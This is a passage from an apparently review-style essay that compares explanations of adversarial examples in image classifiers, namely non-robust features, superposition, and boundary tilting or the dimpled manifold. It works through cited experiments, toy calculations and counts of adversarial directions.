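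Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that an attacker plants in training images so that a network connects it with a label. The comparison fails in one respect, because a backdoor works only on images that carry the planted mark, whereas the networks trained on wrong labels succeeded on untouched photographs. Those photographs must already have contained the patterns. In another *Distill* commentary, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer found more direct evidence that such patterns exist. They trained networks on only the finest detail in images, which looks meaningless to people, and the networks still learned to classify.

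The low ratios also have a simpler explanation. Images filtered by an ordinary network look like the photographs the filtering started from, and those photographs are unrelated to the assigned labels. Nothing in a method that never uses labels would make it favor a faint pattern over everything visible in the picture. The network may therefore not have picked up the pattern, even though the pattern helps predict the class.

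The remaining disagreement is partly about words. The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether such features are real aspects of the world. Li and colleagues count a feature as real only if it helps under many kinds of training, while Ilyas and colleagues require only that it predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted in 2019 that some useful features might be learnable only by certain network designs.

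### Why training picks up fragile patterns

The definitions explain why a network may use a fragile pattern, but not why it would learn one rather than a robust pattern. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, study this question using data constructed to contain both kinds. They prove that ordinary training by gradient descent mainly learns the non-robust feature. Adversarial training strengthens learning of the robust feature and suppresses learning of the non-robust one. Their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, agree with the proof.

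In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) observed the suppression in small networks that compress 100 input values into 20 and then reconstruct them. Elimadi multiplied 30 of the inputs by 6, labeling them robust, and the other 70 by 0.2, labeling them non-robust. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 non-robust inputs at each of four settings, while ordinary training dropped none at two of those settings.

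The design almost guarantees this exact match. At the setting where inputs are active least often, the attack's budget is about 0.95 and the value of an active weak input is about 0.19, so the attacker can change such an input by about five times its own size. The task also has no labels, so "non-robust" here means weak rather than "predictive but fragile".

### What "byproduct" means, and whether it implies large regions

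In this account, adversarial examples are a byproduct of learned features, where a feature is any function of the image that predicts its label, regardless of how a network stores it internally. Training for accuracy rewards the use of every such function, including those that a small perturbation can reverse, and using those makes the network vulnerable. The experiments with wrong labels are good evidence that standard attacks on ordinary networks exploit these fragile functions. Nakkiran's attack produces other adversarial examples within the same perturbation budget, but nobody in the exchange measured which kind is more common around a typical image.

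The account predicts that most images lie a short distance from an input that the network misclassifies, because a small perturbation can reverse a pattern that the network relies on heavily.

This view doesn't by itself predict how large adversarial regions are. The definition concerns only the single most damaging perturbation of each image, so an isolated adversarial point would satisfy it. The adversarial region in the two-cloud model is broad, but that is because the classifier is linear, which is the assumption Goodfellow and colleagues started from.

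The number of adversarial directions is also a poor guide to the number of features. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that the adversarial subspaces that Tramèr and colleagues found networks share correspond to shared non-robust features. But a single fragile feature can produce many adversarial directions if its boundary is flat and close to the image.

A network that relies on fragile patterns could have class regions of any volume. Close to an image, an attack can easily reach a region that random noise would almost never hit. Usefulness and robustness are averages over natural images and their close neighbours, so they place no limit on what a network does with television static, where Salvatore and colleagues made their measurements.

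## The view that features stored in shared directions interfere

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature by what it predicts, regardless of how a network stores it. The superposition hypothesis is about how networks store features. Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, called activations, and a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. A layer in superposition stores more features than it has activations. Some of the directions then have to overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that this interference is at least one cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one.

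### How a layer holds more features than dimensions

In the simplest case, two features share one number. For example, "dog" might raise the number and "truck" might lower it. If the two rarely occur together, the next layer can read both, using one ReLU to pass on the positive values and another to pass on the negative values with their sign flipped. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), the error of such a readout shrinks towards zero as the features become sparser (active less often). A purely linear readout always leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

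Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training produces such arrangements. Their small networks squeeze a list of feature values x through a narrower layer h and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The columns of W are the feature directions, and b is a list of adjustable offsets called biases. When the network had two dimensions for five features that were always present, it stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

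Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so if one feature has the value 1, its two neighbours each read 0.31 and the two far corners each read −0.81, though none of those four features is present. The ReLU removes the negative readings. A bias of −0.31 would remove the positive ones, but it would also weaken genuine signals. This trade-off is worthwhile when features are sparse, because a second feature is seldom present to add to the interference.

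High-dimensional layers have room for far more features, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. That room is useful in ordinary networks such as ResNet-18, a standard image network that has to tell 1,000 ImageNet classes apart using the 512 numbers that feed its final layer.

### How slight activations add up

Let aᵢ be the value of feature i, and let εᵢ be the overlap (the inner product) between its direction and that of a target feature. The target then reads

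its own value + Σ aᵢεᵢ.

An attacker who changes each of the other features by a small amount δᵢ adds Σ δᵢεᵢ to this reading. Each term is tiny, but the attacker can choose the sign of each δᵢ so that the terms add up rather than cancel.

For example, suppose that 100 features share 20 dimensions, with directions of length 1 spread as evenly as possible. The typical overlap is then about 0.2 in size. If the target is absent and the bias is −0.2:

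- An ordinary input with three other features at 0.5 typically produces a false reading of about 0.17, which the bias removes.
- An attack that changes all 99 other features by 0.05, each in the direction of its overlap, produces 99 × 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 0.99. About 0.79 remains after the bias.
- The same changes with random signs typically produce about 0.1, which the bias removes.

The arithmetic is the same as in Goodfellow and colleagues' account, with overlaps in place of weights. Their account doesn't explain why training would produce weights that respond to things unrelated to the class. This view suggests that such weights are a side effect of storing more features.

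The attack has a Euclidean length of about 0.5. Pushing the target directly by that length would add 0.5 to its reading, so overlap roughly doubles the effect. The best attack pushes the target both directly and through overlap, and gains a factor of √(100/20), or about 2.2. For n evenly spread features in m dimensions, the gain is √(n/m). With 1,000 class directions in 512 dimensions, the gain is only 1.4, and a tenfold gain would require 100 features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis argue that the effect builds up over layers, because false activations in one layer become inputs to the next.

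This view is mainly about how close an input is to a false activation, since overlap between features shortens that distance. Every input past the threshold activates the feature, so the region beyond it also has some extent, but the view does not predict its volume.

### Toy networks under attack

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea with attacks limited to a tenth of the average length of an input. In the example above, an attack of that relative size would add only about 0.17 to the target's reading, so it would succeed mainly where ordinary interference had already brought the reading close to the threshold. Attacks based on gradients worked poorly because the ReLUs in very sparse networks are off 99% of the time, which makes the gradient zero. The team instead used the overlaps to calculate the best attack on each output, then kept the most harmful one. Vulnerability more than tripled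 as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

More training data wouldn't necessarily help, because superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited data. But Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, and noted that some convincing explanations don't involve it.

Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks, varying how often each feature was present, from always to a tenth of the time. Sparser features led to more superposition, and vulnerability rose with it. Under the calculated attacks, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99. Vulnerability also rose under a gradient attack with a little added noise, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs.

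Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs, so this experiment varies two things at once. Gorton and Lewis expect the change in inputs to work against their result, since fewer active features leave fewer ReLUs open to attack. Their next experiment avoids the problem by comparing networks trained on the same data with and without adversarial training. Adversarial training lowered both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In one pair, the average overlap in the ordinary network was about twice that in the robust one.

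Many of the robust networks were harder to fool than their number of features per dimension would suggest, so the arrangement of the directions seems to matter too. Elhage and colleagues had also found that adversarial training reduced superposition, but they had to make the attacks 80% as long as the input to remove it completely.

### Classifiers with a narrow layer

These toy networks only reconstruct their inputs. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) studies classification, using an artificial task. Each class has its own group of input values, and the correct label is the class whose group has the largest sum. A linear network must pass the inputs through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. Because the labeling rule is known, the researchers could recompute the true label after each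 attack and count only attacks that left it unchanged.

If W is the matrix that maps inputs into the narrow layer and w₁ and w₂ are the directions from which the network reads two classes, the best perturbation from class 1 towards class 2 is proportional to

Wᵀ(w₂ − w₁).

Inputs from a third class also change if that class's direction overlaps with w₂ − w₁. Projected gradient descent found perturbations whose cosine similarity to this formula was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. This similarity is weak evidence for superposition. In a linear network, the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, so a gradient attack should follow it whether or not the directions overlap.

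Changing the width of the layer is a better test. When the layer had one dimension per class, the network learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempted attacks all failed. With more classes per dimension, robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 fell steeply:

| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
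| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The figures for one class per dimension are below 100%, presumably because ordinary errors and attacks that change the true label also lower robust accuracy. The number of classes doesn't explain the fall, since robust accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions but 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions.

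The same task suggests why attacks transfer from one network to another. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When certain pairs of classes tended to be active together, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to be active together, the networks learned almost the same arrangement, apart from a rotation, and 98% transferred. Rotating all the directions together doesn't change how they overlap, so the best attack on one network is also the best attack on the other.

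Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, to classify photographs, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation changed the score of every class other than the original and the new one. One attack that changed the network's answer from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between these side effects and the overlaps of the class directions was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. In networks with no narrow layer, the correlation also rose when the researchers penalised large weights more heavily, which reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used.

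However, widening the layer hardly changed the networks' vulnerability. As the layer grew from two dimensions to ten, the average overlap between classes fell from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack at 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Accuracy without an attack rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, so the share of correct answers that survived the attack fell from about 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues cite the nearly flat accuracy under attack as evidence that vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity. But it also means that overlap in the last layer of these networks doesn't predict how often attacks succeed, although it helps predict their side effects.

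Overlap in earlier layers could still be responsible, and the paper only begins to explore those layers. It concludes that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

### Looking for superposition in ordinary networks

Nobody has a complete list of the features inside an ordinary image network, so nobody can count them or measure all their overlaps. Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each list of activations from only a few of them. They expect the reconstruction error to be higher when there is more superposition, because the autoencoder then has more features to represent with the same number of active directions.

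Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders on four versions of ResNet18, one ordinary and three adversarially trained on ImageNet with Euclidean budgets of 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders had lower errors on the more robust networks. They infer that adversarial training reduces superposition in real networks too, and say they have no other hypothesis for the lower errors.

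The activations may vary in fewer directions. An autoencoder with eight active directions could perfectly reconstruct activations that varied along only eight perpendicular directions, but it would do badly if they varied equally along 50 at once, even though no two features overlapped. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, found that stronger adversarial training of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, concentrated the variance of its activations in fewer directions. The autoencoder error was 2.65% lower for the robust model than for the ordinary one, and the robust model used 26% fewer autoencoder features on a task that involves working out which of two people a sentence refers to. These results extend the ResNet18 pattern to language, but they don't distinguish less overlap between features from simpler activations.

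Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder features each image activated. On average, in the last stage of ResNet18, ordinary images activated 126 features and images attacked with projected gradient descent activated 351. This fits the idea that an attack works through many slight activations, but images attacked with the single-step fast gradient sign method activated only 128. An autoencoder may also spread unfamiliar activations over many features for reasons unrelated to the attack.

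A different measure gives less consistent results. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, calculate the share pᵢ of an autoencoder's total activation that goes to each feature i, and define the effective number of features as

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

If a layer uses k features equally, F is k. Rarely used features add little to F. The paper's measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons.

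Adversarial training does not always lower the number of effective features, as it would if robustness required less superposition. In small networks with ten classes, it often lowered the number, by up to 60%, but with two classes it could double it. Wider networks were also more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity gain features that help them resist attacks, while networks without it have to lose some.

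This contradicts the simplest version of the superposition account, but perhaps not the mechanism it proposes. F measures how many features a layer uses and how evenly it uses them, not how much their directions overlap, and a network could add features in an arrangement that is hard for an attacker to exploit. F also depends on the quality of the autoencoder, and Bereska and colleagues recommend using F only for comparisons.

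None of these studies changed the amount of superposition in an ordinary network and then measured its robustness, and Gorton and Lewis say they know of no way to do so. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is still unknown how common this mechanism is in ordinary deep networks.

### Fragile patterns or crowded layers

Elimadi combines this account with that of Ilyas and colleagues. On this view, adversarial training makes a network discard its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and less superposition. The main evidence is the toy experiment in which adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 inputs built to be non-robust. That left 30 features in 20 dimensions, or 1.5 per dimension instead of 5.

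But those inputs were also thirty times weaker than the others, and that alone may explain the result. The training loss is the squared error, so dropping a weak input raises the loss only about 1/900 as much as dropping a strong one.

Elimadi also ran the experiment with 100 inputs that all had the same distribution, so no input was more fragile than any other before training. Adversarial training again made the network drop more features than ordinary training did, and the dropped features tended to have the more harmful overlaps. Adversarial training can therefore reduce superposition even when the data contain no separate class of non-robust features.

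Stevinson and colleagues disagree with Ilyas and colleagues about what causes fragility. They argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that decide the class. In their artificial task, every input is genuine evidence for its class and the true rule treats all inputs alike, so nothing in the data should make a network fragile. Networks with a narrow layer are fragile anyway. The two-cloud model of Ilyas and colleagues, by contrast, can have just two measurements, and a classifier with room for both is still vulnerable because one of them is faint. Fragile patterns and superposition can therefore each cause adversarial examples without the other.

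The experiments with wrong labels are harder to explain by interference alone. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations contain mixtures of useful features, so a second network can learn from them. In the example with 100 features in 20 dimensions, a fifth of the best perturbation's squared length lies along the target feature. When the labels are random, a second network could learn from that part, much as in Goh's leakage argument. But that part is much weaker than the visible content, so it doesn't easily explain why networks trained on the shifted labels relied more on the perturbations than on the visible content. Gorton and Lewis don't test their explanation on either data set.

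## The view that boundaries run close to the data in directions the data never use

Training corrects a network only on its training images, which lie in a thin part of input space called the data manifold. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) calculated in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that 98 of the 3,072 perpendicular directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10, and 216 account for 95%. Moving a photograph along most of the other directions gives an image unlike any in the training set, so training hardly penalises a network for reacting strongly to such a move. A decision boundary could therefore separate the classes well along the manifold and still run so close to it that an attacker would cross the boundary by moving an image slightly off the manifold.

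### A boundary that leans

For example, suppose each image consists of two numbers. The first lies between −1.3 and −0.7 for cats and between 0.7 and 1.3 for dogs. The second stays between −0.001 and 0.001 and has nothing to do with the class. On a graph, the data form two flat horizontal strips, and a vertical boundary through the origin is a distance of 1 from the middle of each.

Tilting that boundary by 89.9 degrees makes it almost horizontal. It still separates every cat from every dog, but it passes only 0.0017 from the middle of each strip. An attacker can now cross it by changing the second number by 0.0017 instead of changing the first by 1.

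Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting. If the second number didn't vary at all, any lean short of 90 degrees would leave every answer unchanged. If the data form one normally distributed cloud centred on the boundary, and s is the standard deviation of the second number divided by that of the first, then leaning from angle θ₁ to θ₂ changes the label of a share

(1/π) · [arctan(s · tan θ₂) − arctan(s · tan θ₁)]

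of the data. With s = 0.001, going from 9 to 81 degrees changes 0.2% of the labels.

In the two-cloud model of Ilyas and colleagues, the attacker also exploits a direction of low variance, but one that helps to predict the label. In the view described here, the boundary can tilt along a direction that does not help to predict the label, so something else must explain why training would tilt it.

Tanay and Griffin blame overfitting. They replaced 5% of their half-black and half-white images with pure noise, so that no classifier could achieve an error rate below 2.5% on new images. With a suitable penalty on large weights, a linear classifier's boundary tilted only 3 degrees from the one halfway between the two class averages. Without the penalty, the classifier fitted every noise image and its boundary tilted 87 degrees. Barely visible perturbations that looked like noise then fooled it,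 much as they fool deep networks.

On handwritten 3s and 7s, weakening the penalty increased the boundary's tilt from about 4 to 83 degrees, and test error was lowest at an intermediate angle. The penalty helps only if the classifier takes pixel values directly as input. When Tanay and Griffin trained the classifier on data rescaled to have equal variance in every direction, its test error was 1.5%, but a perturbation of length around 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it. They suspect that deep networks have a non-linear version of the same problem.

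### The dimpled manifold

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, by Adi Shamir, Odelia Melamed and Oriel BenShmuel, describes what such a non-linear version might look like. It pictures all natural images as a horizontal sheet halfway up a box, with clusters of cats and clusters of guacamole arranged on it like the squares of a chessboard. When the researchers trained a small network on data of this shape, its boundary lay almost flat against the sheet, passing slightly below the clusters of one class and slightly above those of the other, rather than forming vertical walls between the clusters.

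They divide training into two phases. In the "clinging" phase, the boundary quickly moves towards the sheet, because misclassified images pull it towards themselves while correctly classified images have little effect. In the slower "dimpling" phase, the boundary bends around the images. If the network's score changes steeply in the vertical direction, shallow dimples, which are easier to learn, are enough to classify the images correctly.

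In this model, adversarial regions lie close to every image. They also extend far and have a large volume, since the network might classify nearly everything below the sheet as guacamole. The perturbations look like noise because they point away from the sheet instead of towards pictures of guacamole.

Shamir and colleagues say that adversarial training deepens the dimples. The shortest attack then runs partly along the sheet, which would explain why perturbations against robust networks often resemble the target class. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures instead that the resemblance arises because adversarial training stops the boundary from leaning. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattens the boundary, which fits the second explanation better, since deeper dimples should make the boundary turn more sharply.

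The evidence for the two phases in realistic networks is weak. For a CIFAR-10 network, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated, as the model predicts, but the distance was already small before training began.

### Attacks along and off the manifold

To test the model on real images, Shamir and colleagues used autoencoders, which compress an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuild it. Small changes to those numbers show approximately which directions keep an image on the manifold. They then ran projected gradient descent without restrictions, only along the manifold, and only perpendicular to it. The table gives the average Euclidean distance to an adversarial example. I calculated the last two columns.

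| Data set | Manifold directions | Unrestricted | Along the manifold | Off the manifold | Along ÷ unrestricted | Ratio for a randomly oriented boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 1.01 | 3.68 | 1.05 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 0.30 | 1.87 | 0.305 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 0.149 | 0.849 | 0.152 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

Attacks that stayed on the manifold had to go about four to six times as far as unrestricted attacks. This difference is weaker support for the view than its size suggests, because the manifold also has far fewer directions. If the boundary near an image is flat and faces a random direction, confining the attack to k of n directions makes it √(n/k) times as long. Only the CIFAR-10 ratio is higher than √(n/k).

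Shamir and colleagues made a similar comparison themselves and found that, on MNIST and ImageNet, the adversarial perturbations were less perpendicular to the manifold than random vectors would be. They suggest that MNIST may differ because even a linear classifier does well on it.

So these networks are about as sensitive, per direction, to unused directions as to the ones the data use. That is still a serious weakness, because a network that ignored the unused directions would have a ratio of 1. But the experiment doesn't show that training makes networks more sensitive to unused directions than to used ones.

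The estimated manifolds are also rough. CIFAR-10 photographs were on average 7.88 away from their rebuilt versions, about 26 times the length of a typical unrestricted attack. Much of the detail in a photograph therefore lies outside the estimated manifold, and an "off-manifold" attack may alter detail that helps to predict the label. Shamir and colleagues link the off-manifold directions to the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues, and regard the two accounts as complementary.

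Yannic Kilcher, who reviews machine-learning papers on YouTube, disputed the model in a June 2021 video. He proposed a "stretchy feature model" instead and published replication code. The abstract he reviewed highlighted the claim that perturbations are roughly perpendicular to the manifold. A later version drops that claim and emphasises the two phases of training.

### Weights that training never changes

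Melamed and colleagues found a simpler reason for networks to react to unused directions, which is that their weights start out random. They studied a network with one hidden layer,

N(x) = Σ uᵢ · ReLU(wᵢ · x),

trained on data that lie exactly in a flat subspace. Only the weight vectors wᵢ change during training, and each update adds multiples of training images to them. The images have no component perpendicular to the subspace, so the perpendicular part of each wᵢ keeps its random starting value however long training lasts.

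Suppose the input has d dimensions, of which the data leave ℓ unused, and an image in the subspace activates k of the m hidden neurons. With the usual starting weights, the perpendicular part of the gradient at that image then has a length of at least

√(kℓ / 2md),

with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). For CIFAR-10-sized inputs with 2,974 unused dimensions and half the neurons active, this is about 0.49. The fewer dimensions the data occupy, the steeper the network is in the directions they leave out.

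A steep gradient doesn't guarantee that an adversarial example exists, so Melamed and colleagues also prove that one does. The same perpendicular direction works for every image in the subspace, with its sign chosen to oppose the network's answer, and only the required length varies. However, the proof applies only when there are far more unused dimensions than neurons. With 2,974 unused dimensions, it covers networks of at most eight hidden neurons.

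If leftover weights are the problem, smaller starting weights should help. Dividing the starting weights by ten divides the guaranteed limits on the perpendicular gradient by ten. In an experiment with MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions, shrinking the first layer's starting weights increased the distance to the boundary for unrestricted and perpendicular attacks, but had almost no effect on the distance for attacks within the subspace.

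A penalty on the squared weights also helps, because it shrinks the leftover part at every step. After T steps of size η with a penalty of strength λ, the leftover part is (1 − ηλ)^T times its original size. Shamir and colleagues used such a penalty for their MNIST network, but with their settings this factor is still about 0.99 at the end of training. Shrinking the leftover part tenfold in the same number of steps would take a penalty about 190 times as strong.

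Real photographs vary at least slightly in most directions, so training does change those weights, though slowly. Melamed and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to curved manifolds.

### Fragile solutions that training prefers

Training can also produce fragile networks through the weights it does change. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) calls it a puzzle that gradient methods tend to find non-robust networks even when robust ones exist. Implicit bias is a training method's tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

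*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves that when a network with one hidden layer is trained without limit on images that are nearly perpendicular to one another, a small perturbation can flip its answer on any training image. The proof doesn't cover new images. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) studies data that fall into clusters, and finds that the same bias in training makes networks accurate on new data but also vulnerable to small perturbations.

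*Feature Averaging* (2024) attributes the fragility to networks learning a blend of several features instead of each one separately. Suppose there are 100 clusters of cats and 100 of dogs, whose centres all lie at distance 1 from the origin in mutually perpendicular directions. One classifier compares an image with a blend of all the cat centres and a blend of all the dog centres. Subtracting a little of every cat centre and adding a little of every dog centre changes its answer once the perturbation reaches a length of 1/√200, or about 0.07. A classifier that finds the nearest individual centre can withstand a perturbation of about 0.71, ten times as long.

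That perturbation is a mixture of the data's clusters, so it uses only directions that the data use. Results of this kind therefore don't need unused directions to explain why boundaries run close to the data. The bias also isn't universal, as *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) cites a proof that gradient training learns robust classifiers for one kind of clustered data.

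*Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024) attributes adversarial vulnerability to incomplete training. If the classes overlap in the directions of high variance, a classifier needs the low-variance directions to tell them apart, and gradient descent learns those much more slowly. Training may stop before the boundary has moved as far as it could from both classes.

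This is nearly the opposite of Tanay and Griffin's diagnosis, in which training fits the low-variance directions too closely. Nakkiran's network trained with wrong labels supports their diagnosis, because it was robust when he stopped training early. Each diagnosis could be right for different data, depending on whether the low-variance directions hold real information about the class or only noise to memorise.

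### Errors on the manifold itself

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a data set whose manifold they knew exactly by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. When they moved an ordinary adversarial example to the nearest point on the manifold, they almost always got the original image back, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. A random perturbation would also leave at nearly a right angle. Because the images have 784 pixels but only six adjustable settings, the perpendicular part of a random perturbation would typically have 99.6% of its total length.

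Stutz and colleagues then attacked the settings instead of the pixels, so that every altered image was still a proper letter. These on-manifold attacks also fooled the networks, but successful examples were much harder to find. For handwritten characters and pictures of clothes, they had to estimate the manifold with generative networks. The attacks on these images made changes a person could recognise, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

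As the training set grew from 250 to 40,000 images, test errors became rarer and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, while ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before. I find this more persuasive than the measurements of angles, because it is what we would expect if extra images constrain a network only along the manifold.

Unused directions can't explain the on-manifold examples, however. Stutz and colleagues regard these as ordinary generalisation errors that an attack finds more efficiently than random testing. The concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues are a clearer case, because the attack never left the data surface and only one direction at each point leads off it.

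### How many directions this view predicts

If training doesn't constrain how a network behaves in directions the data don't use, the decision boundary can lie close to an image in any of them. Random starting weights also make the network respond to changes in all of these directions. In CIFAR-10, 216 directions hold 95% of the variance and 2,856 remain, so an adversarial subspace could have thousands of dimensions.

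That number is an upper limit, and an attacker's perturbation budget determines how many of these directions are usable. If the boundary near an image is a single flat surface, the number of mutually perpendicular perturbations within the budget that reach it is about the square of the ratio of the budget to the image's distance from the boundary. With the average CIFAR-10 distance of 0.30 and the usual budget of 0.5, only two do. Reaching the boundary in all 2,856 directions would take perturbations of length 16, which would be plainly visible.

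A network with ten classes has several boundaries near each image, and Shamir and colleagues expect these to face roughly perpendicular directions. Each wrong class could then add a few directions of its own, but the total would still be far below the number of directions unused by the data.

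## How large the adversarial regions are when measured

In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues introduced and proved the square rule for counting perpendicular fooling directions, and used it to make the first direct count of such directions on trained networks.

### Counting perpendicular directions

Suppose the boundary is a flat wall at distance D from an image, and an attacker can move the image a distance ε. A move reaches the wall only if the cosine of the angle between it and the shortest route is at least D/ε. Now take k moves at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of their cosines add up to at most 1, and each square is at least (D/ε)². Therefore

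k ≤ (ε/D)².

An attacker can reach this limit by tilting all k moves equally towards the wall, just as the three edges at a corner of a cube make equal angles with the diagonal through it. Each cosine is then 1/√k. The number of fooling directions is therefore (ε/D)², rounded down, or the number of input dimensions if that is smaller. Tramèr and colleagues' proof is correct, but when they apply the result to a network's loss, their printed formula has the ratio upside down, which would make the count fall as the budget grows.

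Real boundaries aren't exactly flat, so the team used the rule only to propose directions. They computed the gradient at an image, built sets of vectors perpendicular to each other and tilted equally towards the gradient, and tested every vector on the network. They tried sets of several sizes and kept the one with the most vectors that fooled the network.

On handwritten digits (MNIST), with changes to the image limited to a Euclidean length of 5, the average number of fooling directions found for a small fully connected network was 44. About 25 of these transferred, meaning they also fooled a second, deeper network. The most vulnerable digits had more than 200 fooling directions. For a convolutional network the average was 15, and about two of those transferred.

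The count depends heavily on the search method. A method that searched only within the linear piece of the network around each digit found an average of 2.6 directions on the same fully connected network. All of these figures are lower bounds, since a better search might find more.

They also depend on the budget, and 5 is a large one, equivalent to changing each of the 784 pixels by about 18% of the full brightness range. In the same paper, moving a digit about 4 towards the nearest real digit of another class was enough to change the answer of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. The budget is therefore larger than some changes that start to turn one digit into another. Under the flat-wall rule, halving the budget would cut the number of directions from 44 to 11, and a budget of 1 would leave one or two.

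The rule fits these networks only roughly. For a slightly deeper network, Tramèr and colleagues measured an average distance of 1.64 to the boundary, for which the rule would allow nine directions instead of 44. Averaging could explain part of the gap, because the count grows with the inverse square of the distance and a few digit images very close to the boundary raise the average count a lot. They also measured the distance along a single-step attack, which may not be the shortest route to the boundary.

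A more serious problem is that the vectors were no longer perpendicular when the network received them. Adding a perturbation can push a pixel below black or above white, and the method clipped such values to the permitted range. Most of a digit's background is already black, so clipping removes much of the perturbation. Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 digits and found that no pair of vectors was still exactly perpendicular after clipping.

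The count is meaningful only if the perturbations are perpendicular. Any region with some thickness in every direction, however small, contains 784 perturbations that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. If the count required only linear independence, it would be 784 for every image on which an attacker can fool the network at all. Nobody has recalculated the average of 44 with the angles corrected.

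An experiment on malware avoids this problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained a network to recognise malicious Android apps from 1,000 yes-or-no features, then flipped groups of up to ten features. No two groups shared a feature, so the changes were perpendicular. On average, 42 groups fooled the network and 22 of those also fooled a second one, while flipping ten features at random caused no extra errors. The team did not check that every altered app would still work as malware.

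They also tested random perturbations of length 5 within the span of the directions, which fooled the first fully connected network 99% of the time and the second 89%. If the boundary is flat, these rates can't hold across all directions in the span. For each perturbation that moves towards the boundary, its opposite moves away, so at most half could succeed. They don't say how they drew the perturbations. If they combined the fooling directions only with positive weights, nearly all the resulting perturbations would point towards the boundary, and a 99% success rate would be unsurprising.

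### Fifty directions around a photograph

Paiton and colleagues built a search that looks for the shortest perturbation that fools the network, then the shortest one perpendicular to the first, then the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on. The search keeps every altered image within the permitted pixel range, so the perturbations don't need clipping afterwards and stay perpendicular.

They applied it to 100 CIFAR-10 test photographs, ten from each class. To save computing time, they stopped the search once it had found 50 perpendicular directions for each photograph, so the true number could be much higher. The perturbations became noticeable somewhere beyond the 50th direction for the ordinary network, and at about the 20th for an adversarially trained one.

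The table shows how many of the 100 photographs could fool a ResNet-50 when changed along each direction within a given Euclidean budget. The counts are calculated from the team's reported accuracies.

| Training and budget | 1st direction | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.1 | 46 | 34 | 17 | 12 |
| Ordinary, 0.25 | 98 | 95 | 92 | 89 |
| Ordinary, 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
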